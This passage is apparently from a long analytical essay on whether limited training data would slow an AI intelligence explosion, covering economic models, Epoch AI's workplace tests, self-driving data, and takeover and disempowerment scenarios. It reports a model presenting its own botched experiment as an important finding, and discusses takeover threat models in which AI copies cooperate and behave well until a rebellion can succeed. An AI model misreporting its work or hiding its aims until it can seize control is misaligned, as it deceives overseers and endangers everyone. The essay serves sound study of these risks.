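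The paradigm tax probably grows at first. Most of the human literature is still useful after AI replaces one major technique, but much less of it is after AI has replaced ten. Once none of the literature applies, the tax can't grow further for that reason. Whether it would prevent acceleration before then depends on how quickly models get better at learning new techniques.

Data limits could also mean that r is higher than the historical estimates suggest. Forethought considers whether data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling. If so, this difficulty would already have slowed past progress a little extra each year, and that extra slowdown would end above the ceiling. Davidson considers a single slowdown at the ceiling more likely.

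Researchers could learn more by measuring how much compute and expert time it takes to teach models new skills at increasing levels of ability. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss why AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions and why it should be public. Davidson still thinks a shortage of training data wouldn't stop AI from improving itself.

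### Data in an economic model

Cunningham and colleagues include data as a separate input in their model. Algorithms, training compute and data together determine how capable AI is, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress accelerates without any growth in chips, data or human labour if

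a + b × c > 1

Here *a* measures how much existing algorithms help researchers find new ones, *b* measures how much their discoveries speed up as AI becomes more capable, and *c* measures how much AI's capabilities rise as algorithms improve.

A lack of data becomes a bottleneck if the other inputs can't make up for it. Better algorithms then raise capabilities by less and less, so c falls. Suppose a is 0.5 and b × c is 0.6. Their sum is 1.1, and progress accelerates. If a data shortage halves c, the sum falls to 0.8 and progress slows.

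A data shortage doesn't change c if it reduces capabilities by the same proportion at every level. If the shortage always lowers capabilities by a third, a 1% improvement in algorithms still raises them by the same percentage as it would without the shortage. The formula therefore supports Davidson's reasoning as long as the proportion lost stays constant, but a growing loss lowers c and can stop the acceleration.

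Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that, to meet the condition, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

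Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even further below 15%. But they also think the gain per point is rising. GovAI similarly concludes that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are likely approaching it.

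The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. If we use Ho's newer estimate of tenfold software progress and leave everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% gain. The productivity figure is probably inflated, so this doesn't show that an explosion has begun. Ho's estimate also includes gains from better data, so how close AI is to the threshold depends partly on whether those gains can continue.

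The calculation has no separate figure for data. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of how much AI companies spend on data, and they ask the companies to publish the amounts.

Acceleration can also begin and then stop, a pattern called a growth spurt. If the cost of training a model has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them, even making that part free would only halve the total cost. A shortage of data could have a similar effect if AI rapidly improved the parts of research where it can check its work, while progress on research judgment had to wait for new examples.

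If companies can buy data from outside, doing so can strengthen the loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data, which makes the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticity of income to capabilities by the elasticity of capabilities to data. For example, if 1% more capable AI raised income by 0.5%, and 1% more data raised capabilities by 0.2%, the loop would have a strength of 0.1. It would need a strength above 1 to sustain acceleration alone, but a weaker loop could still add to the other loops. They expect such loops to be slower than one that runs entirely within AI research, since customers first have to adopt the AI and pay for it.

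## Skills for which few records exist

In the takeover scenario, an AI that has mastered AI research soon surpasses people in nearly every other field, including some, such as surgery, diplomacy and factory work, for which AI companies have few records of how people do the job. Whether this takes months or decades depends on how much experience the AI needs in each field and how quickly it can get that experience.

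### Reed's argument

Reed expects a long wait. The title of his essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would score higher and higher on its tests without getting much better at most work outside. He argues in five steps:

1. Nobody becomes good at most things without practising them.
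2. AI companies don't have records that would let their models practise most jobs.
3. Better sample efficiency can't make up for this, because often there is no relevant data at all.
4. Simulations can't make up for it either. Automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and some of the necessary information appears only when real customers, voters or rivals react.
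5. AI will therefore master most fields only after people put it to work throughout the economy.

To test the second step, Reed asks how well AI would write programs today if the internet had never existed. Developers would have the same chips and talent but no public stock of code, and he guesses that replacing it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At an illustrative $50 an hour, 20 billion hours would cost $1 trillion for programming alone.

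Reed thinks most other fields are in that position now. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing it. Training a model on the advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed says Anthropic's Claude, for example, can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

Games may be a poor example, because AI can learn them quickly once developers try. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that leading models struggled with the video game Slay the Spire, but six months later won over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This result fits Reed's first step if the models had practised on that game, but counts against him if they learned to play it from general training. Either way, a computer can run a game as often as developers like and score every attempt,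 which it can't do with a real negotiation.

Reed takes his argument about customers and rivals from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they buy, and nobody has that information until they have the choice. A simulated market can therefore contain only its designer's guesses about what people want. Reed compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning for each game, but the other players make his plans worthless within minutes.

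No simulation can contain information that doesn't exist yet, so this part of Reed's argument is sound. But human entrepreneurs don't have that information either, and an AI could outperform them if it learned from customers faster than they do. The argument does imply a minimum time for this learning, which varies widely by field. An online shop can learn within days which of two prices brings in more money, while a drug company may wait years to find out whether a treatment works.

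Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. He expects AI companies to acquire skills through customers and real-world work, perhaps by taking over one industry after another. They might also build their own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Either approach would take time and a lot of money.

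### High scores and unfinished work

Success can be hard to judge even in programming, the field with the best records. Automatic graders accept some SWE-bench solutions that the software's maintainers would reject. The graders typically check whether a program passes its tests, while maintainers also have to understand the code and keep it working for years.

A company can therefore improve a model's score without making its work more useful. Suppose automatic graders accept 60% of a model's solutions and maintainers would use half of those, or 30% of the total. If training raises the automatic score to 80% but maintainers would now use only three-eighths of the accepted solutions, the useful share is still 30%.

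Epoch AI looked for the same gap in its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes.

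The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

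Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore perform very differently in practical work.

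The November test also supports Reed's claim that automated researchers would struggle to judge success. The models ranked their own work above better work by people. If a company let such a model grade its own training examples, the next model would learn to make the same mistakes.

But the gap is also closing. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 percentage points in about a month. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Companies may get little value from a model that does 80% of a task well, because someone has to find and fix the rest. Once the model is reliable enough, they may hand over the whole task.

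All of these tasks are done on a computer, where records are easiest to collect. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, so it excludes most actual jobs, as Mollick acknowledges.

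### Why Patel changed sides

Dwarkesh Patel used to agree with Reed that AI would have to learn from wide use. Reed credits Patel with the idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes superintelligent by working across the economy instead of in isolation. Transformer quotes Patel as suspecting that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field", meaning step-by-step records of experts at work.

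Patel also argued that AI companies pay to build one valuable skill after another into their models, which suggests that they expect the models to remain bad at applying what they know to new work. But the companies could be doing this because they need those skills in the products they sell today, even if they expect to discover a better way of learning next year.

Patel had reversed position by November 2026, when *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) appeared. Patel now thinks AI could match the best experts in every field as early as 2027, because automated research would produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

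Replying to critics later that month, Patel conceded that current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can't do the work of Patel's video editor. But it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, even though nobody designed it for each task. Patel expects the next jump to be just as broad, because a better way of learning is useful in many fields. For example, researchers first developed reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, then found them useful elsewhere.

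Cindy Wu, one of the critics, objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into something a computer can measure. Patel replied that researchers could measure general ability directly, for example by how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This would test learning speed well, but a game gives immediate feedback, unlike most work in management or medicine.

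Patel also argues that companies can improve their data without experts in other fields, because the people who have improved pretraining data are machine learning researchers. The evidence comes from Patel and Han's experiment on public collections of text, which left out the tasks and demonstrations that companies buy from lawyers, bankers and other experts. The experiment therefore can't show that companies don't need this material.

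Other researchers disagree about the timing. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil expects AI to beat any video game on the online store Steam by 2027, and robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about 13 years after the date for video games.

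### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, accepts that today's models transfer their skills badly, but argues that critics confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm could master either game. Similarly, a physicist can't start work as a doctor without medical training, but could have used the same ability to learn to become a doctor instead.

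Davidson therefore expects the AI that comes out of an intelligence explosion to have a learning algorithm efficient enough to pick up jobs it doesn't already know from about as much experience as a person needs, or less. Reed's missing records would still matter, but companies would need far fewer of them.

He sees four ways to develop such an algorithm:

- **Better training from scratch.** People show that a learner can manage with little data, but Davidson is unsure whether the training of language models can become as efficient.
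- **In-context learning.** A model can already pick up a new skill from material it reads while working, without any change to its parameters, and it needs much less data than in training. Davidson expects this to improve enormously, probably with models that store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words.
- **Synthetic data.** AI could expand a few real examples into many practice examples. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, works in a similar way, since it plans with a model of the game that it has learned from play.
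- **A new approach.** If deep learning can't become efficient enough, automated researchers could search for something else.

Researchers would develop the new algorithm mostly on digital tasks, so it might fail in a hospital or on a building site. Davidson proposes developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. For instance, a method developed on mathematics and programming should be able to learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a government's outdated computer systems. Researchers would add a few real-world tasks and keep the methods that transferred best.

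He also compares this with evolution. Human learning evolved to help people hunt on the savanna, yet people can use it for string theory. Evolution did not select for skill at mathematics, whereas AI companies could deliberately look for algorithms that work outside the fields they were developed in.

Davidson is right that learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks, but most of his examples show only that an algorithm can work in a new field if it has plenty of data there. AlphaZero had to play millions of new games to learn each board game. Transformers work for images, sound and robot control, but researchers had to train them on a lot of data of each kind. Human learning is his only example of an algorithm that stays efficient in fields far from the one it developed in.

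The human example also has a weakness, because evolution tested learning on the real world for hundreds of millions of years, and people may be born with useful expectations about objects, bodies and other people as a result. This supports Reed's doubt that automated researchers could find such an algorithm without varied real problems to test it on. Davidson's test partly addresses this doubt, because digital tasks are more varied than Reed allows. But nearly all of them give clear, quick results, so a method could pass on every one and still fail at work where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

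According to Transformer, sceptics also see a catch-22 in using synthetic data for such work, because models won't understand messy real-world settings well enough to simulate them until they have data from those settings. In-context learning might avoid this problem if a model could learn from a few real examples, but nobody has yet shown this for a whole job.

### Learning to drive

Driving is a useful test of these arguments because both teenagers and machines learn to do it. Transformer compares a teenager's 20 hours of practice with Waymo's training but gives no figure for Waymo.

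By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to an analysis *Fortune* reported on that November. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 9 million hours, or 450,000 times the teenager's practice. The cars drove these miles after Waymo had judged them good enough to carry passengers, so the total doesn't show how much practice they needed to learn to drive. It also leaves out simulated driving and earlier tests with a person at the wheel.

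The comparison makes the teenager seem to learn faster than they do, because it leaves out the 16 years they have spent learning how objects move and how people behave. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours, and Waymo's 9 million hours are only about 100 times as much. But the teenager also learned much else in that time and can use it for any other job.

These figures partly support Davidson, because a learner with a broad understanding of the world can add a new skill in 20 hours, and an AI could acquire that understanding once and copy it to every machine. They also partly support Reed, because the teenager gained that understanding by moving around in the physical world, which an AI confined to a data centre could not do.

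Waymo's standard is also higher. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a beginner, whereas the analysis found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Some of the extra data may have gone into making the cars much safer than people.

In late 2026, Waymo's cars were still better at ordinary driving than at handling unusual situations. According to *Fortune*, they were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets in mid-November. But on November 11, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Most people would know what the patrol cars meant even if they had never seen that situation.

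In Transformer's summary, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from self-driving cars. Developers improved the cars in a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which each version gathered experience for the next. The process took decades instead of hours because a car can't safely crash millions of times to learn what works. Sceptics expect similar delays wherever mistakes are dangerous.

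A more efficient learner would need fewer rounds of practice, which would shorten the process. But a company also needs data to prove that its system is safe, and faster learning doesn't reduce the amount required. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, even if the cars had learned to drive in 20 hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drove 200 miles a day would take five months to cover that distance.

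Companies can get evidence sooner from less serious accidents, and regulators might accept a lower standard. But in medicine, aviation and other fields where failures are rare and serious, proving that an AI is safe could take longer than teaching it.

### A thousand workers for each job

Davidson estimates how quickly companies could collect the data for other work if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. He calculates that this would give AI 300 years' worth of experience in each job within four months.

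The arithmetic works if a year means a working year. A thousand people working for four months work 4,000 months in total, or 333 years. At 2,000 hours per working year, 300 years is 600,000 hours, so each person would have to record 600 hours, or about 35 a week. If Davidson had meant 300 years of continuous recording, each person would have to wear the camera for more than 21 hours a day.

The total cost seems manageable. Suppose there are 5,000 distinct jobs and companies pay each worker an extra $20 an hour. They would need 3 billion hours of recordings from five million people, which would cost $60 billion. That is well below the yearly spending on data that Depue expects by 2030.

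Whether 300 years are enough depends on sample efficiency. If a person learns a job in one year, 300 years are enough for an AI that needs up to 300 times as much experience. Davidson puts the ratio between a model's training data and a person's lifetime of experience at 100,000 to a million. If AI needed that many times as much experience to learn a job, it would have to become about 330 to 3,300 times as efficient before the plan worked. The real ratio for a new job is probably lower, because a trained model already knows a lot that is relevant.

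Reed guesses that teaching an AI to program without the internet would take tens of billions of hours of human work. Davidson's plan provides 600,000 hours per job, at least 30,000 times less. But Reed is describing today's algorithms, while Davidson assumes that an intelligence explosion has already produced much better ones.

Many recordings of the same four months are also less informative than one long career. A problem that each worker meets about once in 100 years has a 95% chance of appearing in 300 years of recordings, which would contain three cases on average. But a crisis that hits a whole industry once every ten years has only about a 1 in 30 chance of falling within those four months, and if it doesn't, none of the 1,000 workers will record it.

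Many decisions also take longer than four months to show their results. A recording can show a manager hiring someone or a doctor choosing a treatment, but not how the choice had turned out two years later. The AI could learn to imitate the decision without learning whether it was a good one. Old company files could supply some of these outcomes, if they also recorded the reasons for the decisions.

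People who build training data report that recordings of this kind are hard to use today. According to Transformer, videos of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson replies that a sufficiently good learner could use messy data, as apprentices do. He accepts that the plan would be slower for skills specific to one position, because the AI would have to follow the only person who holds it.

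The jobs may also change while the AI is learning them. Reed credits Herbie Bradley with observing that people change how they work once AI takes over some of their tasks. A recording made before then could teach the AI an outdated version of the job. Reed expects that companies would have to keep collecting data as they introduced AI, though each update might need much less than the first round.

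Both sides of the debate mostly agree that a superhuman AI would still have to wait for the results of certain experiments. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, where it might take 60 years to learn which ones work. A better learner could choose more promising medicines to test or find earlier signs of success, but it couldn't observe a 60-year result any sooner.

### Whether companies would share their data

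Davidson's figure of four months assumes that everyone cooperates, and he considers refusal the bigger uncertainty. A company's records of how it works may be its main advantage over competitors. If an AI company trains on those records, it can sell the same ability to everyone else. Today, AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Davidson proposes two kinds of deal. In one, the AI company pays the data's owner more than the profits the owner could expect to make from the data, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. It could afford this because it would use the data across the whole economy. In the other, the AI company trains an AI on one company's data and lets only that company use the result. The data's owner keeps its advantage, which now lies in an AI instead of in its employees.

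He finds the exclusive deal more convincing, but it is much slower than the original plan. Suppose a company has 20 people in a certain job. They would need 15 years to record 300 years of experience, 50 times as long as 1,000 people would. If the AI learned as efficiently as a person and needed only three years of experience, the same 20 people could provide it in about two months. An exclusive deal can therefore lead to fast automation only if the AI learns nearly as efficiently as people do.

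Either deal could fail. Davidson mentions that owners might hold out for a better price or want to keep running their own business. They may not trust the AI company to keep its promises, and employees may resist training their replacement. Laws on customer data could add delays, although Davidson doubts they would be long.

Reed thinks organisations with rare data have far more bargaining power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as already using this power. He expects Europe to have it too, because its long history in science and industry has given it a lot of data. If he is right, governments might treat such data as a strategic asset and limit who can buy it.

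Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this resistance. Once one company in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, the others must follow or lose customers. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

That guess doesn't apply to hospitals, courts, armies or government departments, which don't usually lose customers to a cheaper rival. Their records are also some of the least accessible, because they are private or secret. AI could do most of the work in online retail or accounting and still have learned little about how a defence ministry makes decisions in a crisis.

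## What a data limit would change about a takeover

A shortage of data could prevent a takeover if AI never acquired some skill that taking control requires, or it could delay one by years or decades. It could also change how a takeover happens, for instance if AI had to learn its skills at work in companies and governments instead of inside a data centre. A government that expects a slow loss of control would watch the places where people use AI, rather than focusing on AI laboratories as it would if it expected a sudden takeover.

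### Whether thinking can replace experience

Some critics of takeover scenarios argue that an AI would need scientific knowledge, new technology and influence over people, and that all three come largely from experiments and experience.

Researchers publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet science doesn't clearly advance any faster. In many fields, progress depends on data that instruments can't yet collect, or on ideas that have to come first. Several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that nobody could have made it much sooner.

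Defenders of the scenarios reply that the number and ability of researchers still strongly affect progress. In many industries, performance improves predictably as investment grows. A society of AIs would also think and communicate faster than people, so one idea would lead to the next sooner.

The history of science is consistent with a large speed-up. Suppose research effort grew a hundredfold over 70 years, but progress only held steady because discoveries became harder. If AI then raised effort another hundredfold all at once, the next 70 years' worth of progress would take about 15 years. This assumes that laboratories and instruments multiply as much as thinking does, but AI can multiply thinking much more easily than it can multiply equipment.

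New technology raises the same difficulty. The critics note that a modern fighter aircraft took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and that new medicines need years of trials. An AI would also need factories, materials and skilled workers, and would have trouble keeping the project secret.

Defenders of the takeover scenario answer that people are slow partly because they are building something for the first time. Similarly, expert video-game players finish a game much faster than merely good ones, even without exploiting bugs. An AI might also need only one powerful technology where thinking can replace most experiments. If ten technologies each had an independent 10% chance of being like that, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. But the chances aren't independent, because many of these technologies would need similar measurements and manufacturing.

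Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to study how far intelligence can make up for slow experiments. An agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. With probability β, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and its choice works with probability r, the share of ideas that are any good. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

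β + (1 − β) × r

If half of all ideas work, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 has a 95% chance of picking one that works, and an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 has a 55% chance, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred works, the chances are about 90% and 11%, and the superintelligent agent is 8.3 times as fast. It can never be more than 9 times as fast, which is the ratio between the two values of β.

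Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but even the right idea has to be tested. When each test took 100 times as long, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4. Luuk calls this a "slow explosion".

The ninefold limit follows from the values Luuk chose for the two agents, not from measurements of real researchers. The simulated agent also can't invent a quicker or more informative test, which is much of what a brilliant experimenter does. Still, some tests can't be sped up, however clever the person running them. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where a test may take seconds. A data shortage would therefore do least to stop an AI from learning to break into computer systems, where it could practise quickly and see at once whether it had succeeded.

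Influencing people is harder to practise in a simulation. The critics observe that history's most powerful leaders relied on personal presence and a reputation for past success, which an AI communicating by text or video would lack. An AI that used a human front man would depend on that person's loyalty, and governments could freeze its money. Defenders reply that people have often ruled through figureheads, and that models learn about people from the internet and from conversations with millions of users.

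Those conversations do provide data, and few other social skills leave such detailed records. But they mostly show how to help or please someone, and an official who hands over authority has far more to lose than a chatbot user. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that participants gave up nothing in some persuasion tests and little in others, such as a £20 bonus they gave to charity. Luuk adds that manipulating one person isn't enough if several people must approve a decision separately.

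These obstacles make it much less likely that an isolated AI could take control within weeks. They don't rule out a takeover, because an AI could eventually run the experiments, hire the workers and learn from its dealings with people.

### What a delay is worth

Many people who fear an intelligence explosion would welcome a delay. When Daniel Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back by a few years, he said it felt like getting "a better prognosis from my doctor", Transformer reports. He has since brought it forward by 11 months. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, said, "Thank God we have more time."

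A delay caused by a data limit would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to prepare. But the number of chips would probably keep growing in the meantime. At the recent rate of about fivefold a year, leading developers would have 125 times as much training compute after three years. If they then found a way to learn from much less data, they could apply it immediately on all those chips, and the intelligence explosion might be faster than one that had started earlier. This depends on investors continuing to pay for chips while progress is slow, which they might not do.

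### Taking over by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Cotra's report on biological anchors implies that training such a system would take far more compute than running it. The developer could use the same amount of compute that training took to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

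The copies could earn money to buy more chips, and they could recruit human allies. Karnofsky sets aside why they would want to overthrow humanity, and supposes that they do and that they cooperate. Rival companies and governments would each have their own AI, but he thinks this balance of power would not help if the AIs worked together. Cooperation is a strong assumption to make about systems that competitors train separately.

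Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The copies might find ways to run more of themselves on the same chips, but this would only add to a population that is already enormous.

The takeover scenario does need data, because each copy of the AI must be about as capable as a person across a wide range of work. Leading models still fall short of that in Epoch AI's tests, and adding copies doesn't help with a skill that every copy lacks.

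The estimate of several hundred million copies also assumes a great deal of training data. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading or writing one. If the training compute could run 300 million copies for a year, the system must have trained on about 100 million years' worth of experience. At ten tokens a second, that is more than 30,000 trillion tokens, or about 100 times the effective stock of human text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Most of the data would have to come from other sources, such as practice in simulated environments.

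By the same calculation, the compute used to train a model on 300 trillion tokens could run about 3 million copies for a year, which is still more than the number of people in the US armed forces. The developer could also run more copies on any chips it couldn't use for training. The number of copies therefore depends mainly on how many chips the developer has, while data determines what each copy can do.

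A large population of AI copies could also ease the data shortage. A million copies working for one day would together gain about 2,700 years of experience. If developers could train on that experience, wide use of AI would supply the skills that early versions lacked.

### AI that learns on the job

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. Companies would put AI in charge of decisions, vehicles and perhaps military equipment. The AIs would mostly behave well while they waited for a chance to act together, and the world would keep using them despite scattered incidents.

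If Reed is right that AI can master most fields only by working in them, this route becomes more likely, because AI would gain its skills and its place in the economy at the same time.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this order of events protects people. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it changes the world over decades and remains under human control. Companies try a new system on less important work before they trust it with more important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

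They cite self-driving cars as support. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Wide use of AI gives people a chance to correct it only if they can tell when it has done harm.

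A system that hides its aims is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Good behaviour at work is weak evidence against a later takeover, because an AI that wanted power would also behave well while a rebellion was bound to fail.

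People also disagree about how long AI will take to spread. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. They also report that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, replies that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Both can be true, because the legal figures count users and the 0.5% to 3.5% counts hours. The AI figures are about two years old, so they show little about how deeply AI has spread since.

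*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the more basic objection that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this doesn't show that they will keep resembling those of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for gradual change doesn't cover the field where a loss of control could be most dangerous.

### Losing control without a battle

People could also lose control to AI without any AI planning it, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As AI takes over more work, companies and governments need people less and respond to them less. People might stay wealthy through investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions.

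Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share people direct falls from 90% to 20%. People would direct more than twice as much spending as before, and ordinary economic statistics would show a boom, but AI would direct four-fifths of the economy.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes how the same process could affect culture and politics. AI-generated material could reshape what people believe, and officials could come to rely on AI until the state ran efficiently without democratic participation. Jedlička also summarises a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which less severe harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

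A data limit would do little to prevent this kind of decline. Separate systems could each learn one industry from the people who work in it, so no single AI has to master every field. And if AI can learn only through wide use, companies have a reason to put it everywhere.

Jedlička mainly criticises these scenarios for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people usually organise, protest and change course. Nuclear power supports this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor note that its safety problems were felt locally and provoked a backlash that severely limited its use in many countries.

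People might resist less if they depended on AI for their income or became attached to it. Jedlička lists both attachment and lock-in among the forces that could shape the outcome. The expectation of powerful AI could also cause a crisis before the AI exists, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička calls such a crisis a "social singularity". A slower route to powerful AI would therefore give people more time to resist, but that time might not be peaceful.

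### How much warning people would get

The amount of warning depends on where AI gains its abilities.

| Course of events | Likely warning | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself in a data centre and then acts | Months, mostly visible to the developer's own staff | Inside laboratories: the pace of research and how much of it AI does unsupervised |
| Many AIs of roughly human ability act together | Years of wide use and scattered incidents, then a sudden change | AI in use, especially where it controls money, equipment or other AI |
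| People hand over decisions a little at a time | Years or decades, with no obvious moment to intervene | Companies and governments: who can still overrule AI, and how often they do |

Reed thinks policymakers focus too much on the first row. According to Reed, AI companies once used their safety frameworks to watch for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, but in 2024 and 2025 the companies came to treat automated AI research as by far the main threat. Reed thinks this attention to laboratories "may well be misplaced", because superintelligence will require a long process of putting AI to work and collecting data.

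Reed notes that AI companies use their own models for programming, so they don't need anyone else's data for it. A model could therefore become dangerously good at attacking computer systems before it was released. If AI companies took over whole industries to get the data, as Reed thinks they might, they would also hold much of the evidence from deployment.

Another objection, from a reader of Reed's essay, is that models sometimes improve suddenly at unfamiliar problems after long training. Data from a few industries where AI is easy to introduce might be enough to cause such a jump. In that case, steady progress in those industries would give outsiders little warning of a sudden general improvement.

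If governments watched laboratories and Reed was right, they would only waste some effort. But if they stopped watching and Reed was wrong, they could miss an intelligence explosion altogether, since METR needed Anthropic's internal data to measure the current speed-up.

Narayanan doubts that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence but still sees a reason to watch how companies automate their research. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving them the hard-to-define work in between. Relying on people for that work would slow AI research but also give them regular chances to check it. A research process that ran entirely without people would remove those chances, and Narayanan considers it a better target for regulation than training runs above a certain amount of compute. OpenAI wrote at about the same time that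 nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

### Whether the explosion is the right thing to argue about

Smith reports that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco and on technology blogs is about whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. By November 2026, Smith increasingly doubted that this was the right discussion.

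A participant in the online thread *Why are we worried about ASI* suspects that there is little to fear without an intelligence explosion. When the participant asks about slower progress, people list problems that seem much like those of other technologies and that society could handle in the usual ways.

Karnofsky's argument answers that sceptic because it describes a threat to all of humanity that doesn't depend on an explosion. It also supports Smith's doubts, since ruling out an explosion wouldn't make people safe. But an explosion would leave them much less time to notice a problem and respond.

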